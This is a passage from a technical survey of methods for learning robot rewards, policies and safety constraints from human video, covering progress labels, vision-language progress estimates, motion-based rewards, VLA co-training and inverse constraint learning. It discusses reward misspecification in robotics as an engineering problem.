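Labelling each frame by the fraction of time elapsed gives 0.2 when the cloth first touches the stain, 0.5 when half the stain is gone and 0.8 when the counter is clean. Now suppose three robots attempt the same job:

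- One pauses for four seconds halfway through wiping and then finishes.
- One drops the cloth halfway through, spends three seconds picking it up again and then finishes.
- One makes all six strokes so lightly that the stain stays, then puts the cloth in the sink.

The table compares three ways of scoring them. The first applies the elapsed-time label directly to the robot's own recording. The other two use networks trained on the person's video to score single frames. One network's input includes only the hand and the cloth, while the other's also includes the stain.

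| Robot | Elapsed time | Network that can't see the stain | Network that sees the stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Gains 0.29 during the pause | Stays at 0.5 | Stays at 0.5 |
| Regrasps | Gains 0.23 during the regrasp | Falls to about 0.1, then returns to 0.5 | Uncertain during the regrasp, then returns to 0.5 |
| Sweeps without cleaning | Ends at 1 | Ends at 1 | About 0.2 while sweeping, uncertain at the end |

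The mistake about the pause comes from using elapsed time as the label. The pause takes up 4 of the 14 seconds, so it counts as 4/14, or 0.29, of the task. A network that scores single frames gives the same score throughout the pause, because the picture doesn't change. But if the person had paused for four seconds in the training video, the label for first touching the stain would have been 2/14, or 0.14, instead of 2/10, even though the picture was the same.

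Both the label and the representation can cause the network to score the regrasp wrongly. In the person's video, an empty hand reaches for the cloth only at the start, so if the representation leaves out the stain, the network scores the regrasp as a return to the start. If the representation includes the stain, the regrasp combines a half-wiped stain with an empty hand. That combination isn't in the video, so the labels don't determine its score. Adding a video of a person who drops the cloth would fill this gap, but labels based on elapsed time would then reward dropping the cloth and picking it up.

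Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the same contrast in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods. Scores based on distance to a goal can penalize a regrasp as a setback, while scores trained on time can reward it whether or not it helps.

The robot scores high for sweeping without cleaning mainly because of the representation, since a network that doesn't detect the stain can't lower the score when the stain remains. The labels don't train the network to detect it either, because the arm's movement in the person's video predicts the elapsed time as well as the shrinking stain does. Even a network that detects the stain has no label for a dirty counter with the cloth already in the sink, because the person never put the cloth away before the counter was clean. A video of a failed attempt would supply that label.

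Back-and-forth movement causes another mistake. The cloth is on the left at 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds and on the right at 3, 5 and 7. A network that can't detect the stain learns the average label for each position, 0.5 for both. Its score rises to 0.5 when the cloth touches the stain, stays there however much the robot wipes, and reaches 1 when the cloth is in the sink. The quickest way for the robot to reach a score of 1 is to put the cloth on the stain once and then take it to the sink.

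Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in TimeRewarder. In their example, a hand looks the same when it reaches for a drawer, four steps from the goal, and when it withdraws, one step from the goal, so the network estimates 2.5 steps for both. They suggest also showing the network several preceding frames. For the wipe, those frames would show the direction of the stroke, but the network would still need to see the stain, or remember the whole job, to know which stroke it was.

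### Asking a vision-language model about shuffled frames

A general-purpose VLM can estimate progress on a task without being trained on it. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) present a method for this, GVL, in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. They define the value of frame *t* in an expert video of *T* frames as *t*/*T*, the same elapsed-time label as before. When they gave the VLM Gemini 1.5 Pro a video's frames in order, it tended to return steadily rising percentages whether the attempt had succeeded or failed.

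GVL therefore shows the model the opening frame, the name of the task and 30 frames in random order, and asks how complete the task is in each. Because the frames are shuffled, the model can no longer just give each frame a higher score than the last and has to use what each frame shows. The engineer then puts the scores back in the frames' original order.

Ma, Hejna and colleagues measured how well the scores matched the true order, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.12 across 250 household tasks with a two-armed robot, and rose to 0.37 when the model was first given one solved example from the same task. Giving the model an example of a person doing the task also improved its scores for the robot.

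GVL was also used to decide which steps of real robot demonstrations to weight more heavily in training. The resulting policies did better on four of seven tasks, the same on one, and worse on two: opening a drawer and removing gears. In both, the camera view did not show progress clearly.

GVL measures accuracy by how well scores match the order of a video's frames, which favours scores that rise with time. Liang and colleagues point out that any such score will do well on a successful video, even if it would keep rising when progress stalls. GVL's developers also warn that the measure may not suit wiping or stirring, where the frames have no unique order. Newer models such as RoboReward and Robometer learn from robot recordings that include failures, which are rare in human video.

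### Rewarding the way objects move

In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Mrinal Verghese and Christopher Atkeson propose dropping time-to-goal values. They instead predict how the relevant objects should move next and reward the robot for moving them that way. They argue that people filmed at home often hesitate or break off to do something else, and that each interruption lowers the value of every earlier frame. A value learned from people must also carry over to images of robots, which look very different.

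The system learns from Ego4D and Epic Kitchens, another collection of first-person video, in four steps:

1. Find the clips whose labels match the task, such as opening a microwave.
2. Locate the relevant objects and follow a grid of points through each clip. Subtract the average movement of the background, to correct for the motion of the wearer's head.
3. Train a network to predict where the points will be in the next frame. Its inputs are the current and previous images, the current points and the fraction of the clip that has elapsed.
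4. Follow points on the same kinds of object in a video of the robot's attempt, and compare their movement with the predictions.

If Δ*p* is a point's predicted movement and Δ*q* its observed movement, the reward for a step adds up, over all the object points,

max(cos(Δ*p*, Δ*q*), 0)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. A point that moves in exactly the predicted direction earns 1, one that is 45 degrees off earns 0.71, and one that moves sideways or backwards earns nothing. The software then scales the total to between 0 and 1.

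With the first version of the reward, the robot unexpectedly kept handling the objects and avoided finishing the task, because finishing ended the attempt and stopped the positive rewards. Verghese and Atkeson then subtracted 1 from every reward, so that each extra step usually lowered the total reward.

The robot started with a policy trained by imitation on ten teleoperated demonstrations. This policy stayed fixed while the robot used reinforcement learning to learn small corrections to its actions. The robot made 100 practice attempts at each task, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The team repeated the training three times for each reward and tested every final policy 20 times.

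| Task | Before practice | After practice with motion reward | After practice with VIP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 77% | 23% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 73% | 8% |
| Wipe coffee grounds into a bin | 40% | 57% | 22% |

After an hour of practice with VIP's reward, the robot performed worse than when it started. In one attempt, the robot missed the microwave handle but still pulled its arm back, and it received some reward from VIP. It received none from the motion reward, because the microwave had not moved. In one of the cloth-folding runs, VIP's reward led the robot to skip picking up the first corner and go straight to the opposite one, where the goal picture showed the gripper.

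These results show that the motion reward can improve a real robot quickly, but they are weaker evidence against time-based rewards in general. VIP is a general model from 2022 that needs only a goal picture, while Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate motion model for each task. They did not compare the motion reward with TimeRewarder, which was designed to reduce some of the same mistakes. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points for the motion reward on the microwave task.

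In simulation, with 20 demonstrations and far more practice, the two rewards did about equally well at opening a cabinet. The motion reward did better on the microwave task and almost matched a handwritten reward. Verghese and Atkeson's simulation tests also included RoboReward, which gives a whole attempt a single score from 1 to 5. It worked better than a reward for success alone but worse than all the rewards that scored every step.

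The reward ignores how far an object moves, so a small movement in the right direction can score as well as a large one. It also misses results that aren't movements. A wiped stain disappears rather than moving somewhere else, as coffee grounds do when someone wipes them into a bin. In the ten-second wipe, a cloth that skims over the stain still moves as the model predicts, so the robot would score well if the tracked points were on the cloth.

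### Using one successful video as a reference

RARM needs only one successful demonstration of each new task. Its network learns to compare five-frame clips by training on ordinary videos. Its training examples of bad matches include clips played backwards, which contain the same frames but show the motion in reverse.

To score a robot, the software compares its latest clip with every clip in the reference video. Each reference clip *j* has a progress value πⱼ, given by its position in the video, and a threshold δⱼ for how good a match must be. If clip *j* is the best match, the robot's progress *p* changes as follows:

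*p* = πⱼ if the match score is at least δⱼ and πⱼ is higher than before; otherwise *p* stays the same

The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever *p* rises and 0 otherwise, so it gets no reward for pausing and is not penalized for a regrasp that matches no part of the reference.

Yang, Wang and colleagues illustrated the effect of the threshold with one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. They had every reward model give one point each time its progress estimate reached a new high. The failed attempt earned 97% as much as the successful one with GVL, 82% with VIP and 50% with RARM. Without the threshold, RARM gave the failed attempt almost twice as much as the successful one. The exact percentages mean little because they come from a single pair of attempts.

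They also used RARM to improve a VLA on a real two-armed robot. After 30 practice attempts, the robot opened a drawer in 19 of 30 tests, picked up an eraser in 17 and passed an object between its hands in 14. With a reward for success alone, it completed these tasks in 16, 9 and 5 tests.

RARM is still vulnerable to repeated movements. The second and sixth strokes of the wipe look alike except for the stain, so confidently matching the second with the sixth could push the progress value too high. Since the value never falls, the robot would keep that credit, and it would also lose nothing if it cleaned the counter and then spilled more coffee on it. Before using a human video as the reference, an engineer should also check that the network reliably matches hands with grippers, which is harder than matching two recordings of the same robot.

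### Labels that can fall

Other recent methods try to fix the time label. World Value Models, by Liang and colleagues, repeats some frames and reverses some sequences in the training clips, then adjusts the progress labels to match. The network learns from the repeated frames that waiting makes no progress, and from the reversed sequences that progress can be lost. Another method, ReTVL, learns from preferences about moments when a robot retries a step.

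ProcVLM estimates progress from a written procedure. It first lists the remaining actions and then bases its estimate on that list, so it can credit a regrasp if the list includes one. But if the procedure is wrong, the score can rise smoothly while the robot does the wrong task.

Reversed video works well for opening a drawer, because the reversed clip shows the drawer closing. It works less well for wiping. A reversed wipe shows a cloth moving back and forth while a stain grows, and a network that can't detect the stain can barely distinguish this from an ordinary wipe. Training would then give nearly identical clips opposite labels, and the network would learn that wiping makes no difference.

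## Training robot policies directly on human video

An engineer can also train a policy without a reward, by teaching it to predict what a person's hands will do next. This is imitation learning with estimated hand movements in place of robot commands. Nobody writes down the task objective, which influences training only because people who want different things move differently. A network that predicts hand movements well may therefore have to learn something about what people want.

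### From a hand to a robot action

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, started from π0.5, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence had already trained on many robots and tasks. They asked people to repeat set tasks while wearing a camera on the head and one on each wrist. They then turned the recordings into training data in four steps:

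1. Recover the hand pose. Software tracks how the head camera moves through the room and estimates the 3D positions of 17 points on each hand.
2. Convert the hand pose to the robot's action format. The palm, middle finger and ring finger together stand in for the end of the robot's arm. If the hand's position and orientation are *W*₀ now and *W*ₜ a moment later, the action is *W*₀⁻¹*W*ₜ, the movement that takes it from one to the other. Movements of the person's head drop out.
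3. Describe each short step in words. The policy learns to predict the next step, such as "pick up the spice bottle", as well as the movement that carries it out.
4. Mix the human data half and half with robot data from the most similar task, and fine-tune the VLA on the mixture.

In the second step, the team took no gripper commands from the human video, because it is hard to judge from video how far a hand is open while it holds something. The policy learned only from robot data when to open and close its gripper.

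Errors in the estimated hand poses also make the trained robots less successful. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, labelled the hand poses in the same cooking videos twice, once using several cameras around the room and once using only the head camera. Robots trained with the multi-camera labels succeeded 42% of the time on average, compared with 25% for those trained with the head-camera labels. Almost all the footage that companies now collect comes from a head camera alone. One remedy, described in *ACE-Ego-0* (2026), is to give the more reliable hand labels more weight in training.

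### Four scenarios that only people had demonstrated

Kareer and colleagues tested the policy on four scenarios in which something important appeared only in the human video. They collected five hours of video for the egg scenario and three for each of the others, and ran 20 to 40 trials per experiment.

| Scenario | What only the human video showed | What the percentage measures | Robot data only | With human video |
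|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spice | The kitchen used in the test | Trials with all three bottles put on the rack | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | The bedroom used in the test | Trials with the necklace in the jewellery box and the hair clip in the organiser | 25% | 50% |
| Bussing | New objects, such as kitchen tools | Items put correctly in the rubbish or the washing-up bin | 53% | 63% |
| Eggs | Sorting by colour | Eggs put in the right carton | 57% | 78% |

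Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports a roughly twofold overall gain. Success at least doubled in the two unfamiliar rooms, but the bussing score rose by only about a fifth.

The egg scenario is the most relevant to learning objectives because it tests whether the robot follows a rule. The robot data had taught the policy to pack eggs into cartons regardless of colour, but the test required white eggs to go in the left carton and brown eggs in the right. Adding human video raised sorting accuracy from 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance, to 78%. The robot also placed four more eggs correctly per trial on average. It must have packed more eggs as well as sorting them better, because for twelve eggs the rise in accuracy would add only about 2.5 correct placements.

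Even so, this is good evidence that a policy can learn a rule from watching people. The robot could already pick up an egg and put it in a carton, but its choice of carton changed. The team did not use the worded steps when testing this scenario, so the rule had to be encoded in the network's movement predictions.

A later version by Kareer and colleagues adds a harder task, where the robot sorts tools into two compartments of a toolbox and latches the lids. The robot data covered the individual movements, but only the human video showed them combined in this way. Adding that video raised the task score by 59 percentage points.

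### Robot experience comes first

Human video helped only if the VLA had already learned from a wide variety of robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the four tests with models pre-trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available variety of scenes and tasks, and with a final model also trained on data from other types of robot. Human video did not help at 0% or 25%. The gains were clear at 75% and largest for the final model. On the dresser task, human video may have worsened performance at the lower levels of variety.

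According to Physical Intelligence, policies fine-tuned without human video stopped improving at the egg task once pre-training included about 60% of the robot data, while policies fine-tuned with human video kept improving. More robot data therefore made the model better at learning a rule from human video that was not in the robot data.

Kareer and colleagues suggest an explanation. They plotted the network's internal features for human and robot images and found that the two sets were separate in models with little pre-training but overlapped in models with a lot. A network that represents a hand and a gripper similarly can apply what it learns from one to the other. The overlap grew along with performance, but the team did not show that the overlap caused the improvement.

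### Twenty thousand hours of hands

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) first trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of first-person human video from homes, shops, workshops and factories, then fine-tuned it on robot data. Their robot has hands with 22 joints, so they converted each human hand pose into joint angles that the robot hand could reach. When they trained on wrist movement alone, the robot gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon.

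They trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and measured how far each model's predictions were from people's real hand movements in 2,000 unseen clips. The error *L* fell along an almost perfectly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the amount of data *D*:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*)

Zheng and colleagues define *D* as the number of hours, but their formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. The error is then 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. With either unit, each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002.

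Robots also performed better after fine-tuning when trained on more human video. Their average task-completion score across five difficult jobs, such as unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, and had not leveled off by then. An engineer could therefore use the prediction error, which is easy to measure, to estimate whether more video is worth buying.

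However, the prediction error is a poor measure of whether the model learned what people wanted. A model can predict most of a reach correctly and still be wrong about which of two neighbouring mugs the reach will end at, because the two paths are nearly the same until the last few centimetres. One of the five jobs, putting playing cards into holders by colour, seems similar to the egg test, but the robot could have learned the colour rule from the 100 robot demonstrations the team used to fine-tune it on that job.

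In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of movement prediction improve with more human data. They held the robot data fixed and raised the human data from 1% to 100% of a pool of about 1,850 hours. Errors in predicting where a robot's wrist would go fell by 10% to 20%, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not fall consistently. In simulated kitchens, their VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, or 13 more successes in 240 trials, which could be partly luck. Zheng and colleagues had over ten times as much video and represented the fingers differently, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

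### Learning with no robot data, or from one video

Some systems learn a task without any robot demonstrations. For *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 minutes of video per task from a person wearing camera glasses. Their software paints out the person's arm, draws a virtual gripper in its place and calculates where each object is relative to each hand. A policy trained on this output can run on a robot without further training, because the robot's software produces the same kind of output, with the robot's gripper in place of the hand.

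The robot succeeded in an average of 92.5% of trials across four tasks: serving bread, restacking cups, watering flowers and turning a crank. Each task had 40 trials. A standard imitation method trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation succeeded in 51%. Part of that gap came from the method. On the bread task, HumanEgo's policy reached 95% when trained on human video and 65% when trained on teleoperation. The relative positions mattered most; on the flower task, adding them to unedited images of human hands raised success from 7.5% to 85%.

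In HumanEgo, an engineer types in the name of each object the system should track and trains a separate policy for each task, so the system doesn't have to work out what the task is about. Success stayed at 85% or above when the team added distracting objects. Because those objects were not on the typed list, the test shows that the policy works despite clutter, but it isn't evidence that the policy learned from the video which objects matter.

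*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one human video of a new task and no retraining. It trained first on 193,462 robot recordings, in pairs showing the same task, and then on 5,847 human videos paired with robot recordings. Given a new video, it repeatedly estimates how far the robot has got through the demonstrated task, predicts what the robot's cameras should see next, and chooses actions to produce that view.

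On tasks requiring skills absent from its training, HOST succeeded 62% of the time on average. The best policy given only a written instruction succeeded 17% of the time, and the best earlier method for learning from one video succeeded 19% of the time. Fine-tuning a policy on 50 robot demonstrations per task achieved a success rate of at most 56% and took over four hours per task, while recording a video for HOST took about 29 seconds.

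HOST's success fell by only four points when the team replaced the objects with unfamiliar ones, and by nine when someone moved an object while the robot was working, so the system does more than replay a path. But it follows the demonstrated procedure, which is a problem when part of that procedure is unnecessary. HOST has no step for inferring the purpose of an action, so if the video shows a person pushing a cracker box out of the way, it might move a box that isn't blocking anything. Chen and colleagues did not test such a case.

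### Motion, object or rule

A higher success rate after adding human video can mean that the robot learned how to move, which object to act on, or what rule determines where things go. Researchers need different tests to tell these apart.

The clearest evidence that human video helps is for learning motion. *FloMo* (2026) describes a policy that predicts how points in a scene will move, and reports that success on new tasks fell from 60% to 7% when human video was left out of training. Without that video, the robot touched the cabinet door in two of five trials but never closed it, and grasped the string in four of five but pulled it only once. It could often find the right object but rarely made the movement that had to follow.

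Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by sorting failures into those where the robot never got near the object and those where it missed by a few centimetres. On five of their six tasks, every failure of the robot-only policy was a near miss. In the test scenes where human video had helped most, it raised success on those five tasks from 29% to 83%. The videos showed people cooking, and nobody had staged the robot's tasks in them, so the policy is unlikely to have improved by learning the tasks' goals. *VioLA* reports the same split between what human and robot data contribute in a humanoid robot. Human recordings taught the robot body movements that the robot-only policy lacked, but the robot-only policy was better at grasping a shampoo bottle (*VioLA*, 2026).

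To test whether a robot has learned which object to act on, an engineer needs a scene in which the same movement would work on several objects. Kareer and colleagues found such a case by accident. When they used human video to train only the part of the system that names the next step, that part correctly produced "pick up the spice bottle", but the part that controls the arm sometimes reached competently for the wrong bottle, one already on the tray. Training both parts on human video worked better.

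The egg task is the best test of a rule, though several rules would earn the same score:

- White eggs go on the left and brown eggs on the right.
- Eggs of the same colour go together, on whichever side.
- White eggs go in one particular carton, wherever it is.

An engineer could distinguish these possibilities by swapping the cartons, placing a brown egg in the left one first, or using blue and green eggs. Kareer and colleagues report none of these variations. Their result shows that the policy learned to send most white eggs one way and most brown eggs the other, but not whether it learned what the people were trying to do.

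### Does anyone need to state the objective?

The case for leaving the objective unstated is that every explicit method so far loses information. Huang and colleagues' system, for example, could infer only goals that engineers had listed. A policy trained on movements isn't limited to a list, so it can learn a rule nobody thought to write down, as the egg task suggests, and the manner of an action, such as a slow stroke with a cloth. It also improves with data. Kareer and colleagues found that a connection between people and robots emerged as pre-training grew more varied, without any special mechanism to create it. Zheng and colleagues saw no sign of a limit to improvement at 20,000 hours of data.

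This evidence supports Physical Intelligence's argument that scale removes the need for engineers to match human bodies to robot bodies by hand. It doesn't show that scale also reveals what people want, because people's goals remain only partly identifiable from footage, however much an engineer collects. Copying the behaviour is enough while the robot's situation resembles the person's. When the situation changes, the policy has to generalise, and how it does so depends on what it learned.

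The argument against this approach is that nobody can inspect an objective that exists only in a network's weights. When the robot puts 22% of the eggs in the wrong carton, it may have learned the wrong rule, misjudged a colour or lost its grip. Each fault needs a different fix, but an engineer can't tell from the score which one occurred. If the system had stored "white eggs on the left" as a sentence, an engineer could read it and correct any mistake before the robot moved.

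Some of these systems produce outputs that can be inspected. π0.5 can output its next step as text, and HOST predicts what its cameras will see. An engineer could stop HOST if the predicted image showed the wrong mug in the gripper. Both outputs describe what the robot is about to do, but not why. The text can also be right while the arm does something else, as in the spice bottle example.

Putting purposes into words may help a robot learn even if nobody reads them afterwards. Yuan and colleagues found that human video transferred better to robots when they cut it into complete actions, each with a recognisable goal, and when they replaced two-word captions with detailed ones. In *EgoLAP*, Zha, Grover and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to describe each second of movement in words, such as how many centimetres the hand moves forward, and to give a physical reason for it. Adding the reasons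 raised average progress on five real tasks from 44.5% to 80.1%.

EgoLAP's reasons are a poor substitute for a stated objective, however. They concern contact and geometry, such as pulling dough towards the body before the next push, rather than what the person ultimately wanted. Google's Gemini models wrote them after receiving the actual movement, so a plausible but mistaken reason would have gone into the training data. When Zha and colleagues had EgoLAP's model predict the current subtask, the positions of objects and the path ahead instead of these reasons, success in simulation fell from 16.4% to 5.3%. The finished policy produces no text while it controls the robot, which keeps it fast but means engineers can't read its reasons for a movement.

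An engineer can still examine an unstated objective by changing the scene and watching what the robot does. Swapping the egg cartons is one such test, and it takes a few minutes. But a test like this can only catch a misreading that somebody has already thought of, whereas reading a written objective can also reveal one that nobody expected.

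## Inferring the constraints people respect without stating them

A person carrying a full cup across a desk steers it around an open laptop, although the straight path over the keyboard is shorter. Researchers who infer constraints look for choices like this, where someone passes up an easier way to reach their goal, because that way may have been off limits. With inverse reinforcement learning, they would explain the detour by changing the reward they attribute to the person. With constraint inference, they keep the reward simple, such as "get the cup across with little effort", and look for a short list of forbidden things to add to it.

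The difference between a penalty and a constraint matters when the robot's circumstances change. Suppose a robot has learned a penalty of 1 unit for passing over the laptop, so it takes a detour with a penalty of 0.4 units. If a chair blocks that detour and the only other one has a penalty of 2 units, the robot will carry the cup over the laptop. A constraint would still rule that out. Lindner, Chen and colleagues prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) that for some pairs of tasks, no single penalty makes the right behaviour optimal in both. But a constraint can be too rigid, since a robot that may never carry water over a laptop couldn't do so even to put out a fire.

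### A cup, a laptop and three paths

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built on the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues had applied to taxi routes. The engineer supplies a model of what is physically possible and the cost of each path. The unknown is *C*, a set of forbidden places, actions or features. The probability of a path is

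P(path | *C*) = exp(−β × cost) / *Z*(*C*) if *C* allows the path, and 0 otherwise

where *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(−β × cost) over every path that *C* allows. This is the noisy-rationality formula with some of the options removed.

A constraint *C* that forbids something the person did gives the video zero probability, so it must be wrong. If *C* instead forbids something the person could have done but didn't, *Z*(*C*) shrinks and the path they took becomes more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out alternatives with the greatest total probability while allowing everything people did.

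Suppose the path over the laptop costs 1.0, the path around the front costs 1.4 and the path around the back costs 1.6. With β = 5, the probabilities are:

| What is forbidden | Over the laptop | Around the front | Around the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Only the back | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Only over the laptop | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Over the laptop and the back | 0 | 1 | 0 |

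The person goes around the front. Forbidding the path over the laptop raises the probability of that choice from 0.11 to 0.73, while forbidding only the path behind it hardly changes the probability. Forbidding both raises it to 1, so a method that only maximises this probability will always forbid everything nobody did. Here the robot would learn never to go behind a laptop, even though the person just had no reason to.

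To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability, and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed paths and the predicted ones. When every video shows the same path, this is minus the natural logarithm of that path's probability. In the example, it falls from 2.17 to 0.31 with the first constraint and to 0 with the second, improvements of 1.86 and 0.31. With a threshold of 1, the method would correctly stop after the first constraint. With a threshold of 0.1, which worked well in Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, it would forbid the back as well. The engineer has to choose the threshold for each problem and can't determine it from the video.

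The measure of fit also doesn't depend on the number of videos. If the back were allowed, the probability that ten people avoiding the laptop would all choose the front would be only 0.73¹⁰, or about 0.04. Ten videos are therefore much better evidence that the back is off limits than one video is, but the divergence is the same in both cases. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another safeguard, which is to subtract a penalty for the size of the constraint set.

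Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned how heavily to penalize distance by observing people cross the same space when it was empty. They then divided the floor into one-foot squares and inferred which ones the walkers seemed to treat as forbidden. The method found the obstacle in the middle but also marked three clear squares. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extends the approach to continuous movement by approximating the movement with a grid.

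The method has two weaknesses that matter for household video. First, it can find a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it, so if one person carried a cup over a laptop, the method would miss the constraint even if a hundred others avoided doing so. Second, it can't find a constraint that nobody is tempted to break. In the simulated grid, one diagonal move was forbidden, but it led away from the goal, so its absence from the demonstrations was no evidence of a rule.

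### Several tasks, unknown goals and no accidents

Filming more than one task in the same place helps to separate what is forbidden from what was merely unnecessary. A person making toast may never touch the oven, but a video of the same person baking shows that the oven is allowed. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) used this idea to find constraints that hold across tasks. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, made it work with neural networks by repeating two steps:

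1. Train a policy for each task that earns as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. Compare these policies with the experts, and choose the constraint that penalises the policies most relative to the experts.

Their hardest test was a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. It could walk through the walls, but doing so broke the constraint. When the method learned from one task, it inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. It approximately recovered the maze when it learned from all ten.

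Even with several tasks, a robot can't distinguish two constraints that differ only in places the experts never go. Kim and colleagues show that one way to identify a constraint exactly requires about as many different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must limit every one of those policies. They argue that a robot doesn't need to identify the constraint exactly. If new tasks come from the same mix as the old ones, enough tasks will give a policy that is, on average, about as safe as the experts and earns about as much reward.

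The method needs the reward for each task as an input, which a video doesn't provide. An engineer could infer the reward first, but a mistake about the goal can produce a false constraint. If someone takes the cup around the front of the laptop to check on a plant there, and the robot has inferred only the goal of getting the cup to the other side, it will look for something the person was avoiding.

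Lindner and colleagues infer constraints without needing to know the reward. They describe each way of behaving by its average totals on a list of features, such as the number of seconds the cup spends near the laptop. They assume that each constraint limits a weighted sum of these totals. Any mixture of safe behaviours is then safe too, so the robot may do anything whose averages are a mixture of those demonstrated. If one person's cup spends an average of 2 seconds near the laptop and another's spends 6, with everything else equal, then 4 seconds is safe. Eight seconds might also be safe, but the demonstrations don't guarantee it. Lindner and colleagues prove that the set of these mixtures is the largest that can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

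In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from cars turning left and right at a junction, then used them for a car going straight on. The car drove safely, but the method needed about 200 demonstrations for it to drive well too. With fewer, the planner sometimes found no permitted plan, and the car waited at the junction. Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly at a new task. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that all the demonstrations must be safe and that someone must supply the features. If those features leave out the distance between the cup and the laptop, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

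Another problem is that many methods need examples of unsafe behaviour or let a robot find them by trial and error. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only safe demonstrations to train a model of how the world responds to actions. They then make small random changes to the expert's actions and use the model to predict the results. If a changed version would have earned more reward than the expert did, they treat it as an example of forbidden behaviour, because an expert who plans perfectly would have done it if it were allowed.

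They compared this method with ICSDICE, which also learns from 200,000 recorded steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robot tasks, a policy trained with the new method broke the hidden constraint 35% to 97% less often. In four simulated mazes, the forbidden area learned by the new method overlapped more closely with the true one, with an average score of 0.71 against 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the method requires a known reward and a record of the expert's commands, and a demonstration video contains neither.

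Habits can mislead all of these methods, just as they can mislead goal inference. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes this problem for experts who depart harmlessly from the behaviour the engineer assumed. The method marks the places the expert skipped as unsafe, so the robot becomes more cautious than it needs to be.

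An engineer who can choose what to film can gather stronger evidence. According to *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), information about a constraint comes from the moments when a path runs right up against it. The paper's method finds where the learned constraint is most uncertain, then picks start and end points that should force the demonstrator to pass close by. In simulation and on a robot arm with seven joints, it learned constraints more accurately than a method that picked these points at random. In the cup example, the engineer would ask people to move the cup from one side of the laptop to the other.

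### Failures and points of no return

Suppose the failure to avoid is a cup hitting the laptop. A cup 2 cm away and moving too fast to stop hasn't hit the laptop yet, but it will. Control engineers distinguish the failure set, which contains the states where failure has happened, from the backward reachable tube, which also contains every state from which failure can no longer be avoided. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that constraint inference recovers the tube rather than the failure set.

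The proof has two steps. First, someone who never fails also never enters the tube, because entering it leads to failure. A person trying to avoid only collisions and a person trying to avoid the whole tube therefore behave in the same way, and safe demonstrations can't distinguish them. Second, the method trains a policy with no constraint and enough randomness to visit every state sometimes. It then gives each state a cost of

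log(how often the policy visits the state / how often the expert does)

which is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert's behaviour is also varied enough to reach every safe state, the states with infinite cost are exactly the tube. Qadri and colleagues add that demonstrations of many tasks can provide this variety when one task doesn't.

They checked the result on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, with about 200 pairs of start and end points. One version of the car could change its speed and direction more than twice as sharply as the other. For both, the learned region resembled the tube they had calculated separately. The more nimble car's tube was barely larger than the obstacle. Earlier studies mostly used nimble systems like this, which helps explain why researchers thought they were recovering the true constraint.

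The tube depends on the body of whoever is acting. Suppose a person is moving a cup towards a laptop at 0.5 m/s and can decelerate it at up to 5 m/s². They need 0.5² / (2 × 5) metres, or 2.5 cm, to stop it. A robot that can decelerate the same cup at only 1 m/s², because of a weaker arm or a looser grip, needs 12.5 cm, so it can't stop in time from 5 cm away, although the person can.

Whether this causes an accident depends on how the robot uses the learned region. If the robot plans ahead with a good model of its own movements and treats the region as off-limits, it will brake early enough. Qadri and colleagues show that any error then only makes the robot too cautious. For example, a nimble robot that learned from a sluggish demonstrator will keep farther away than it needs to. But a robot that only checks whether its present state is in the region, and assumes that it can recover from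 any state outside it, will get within 5 cm of the laptop and be unable to stop in time.

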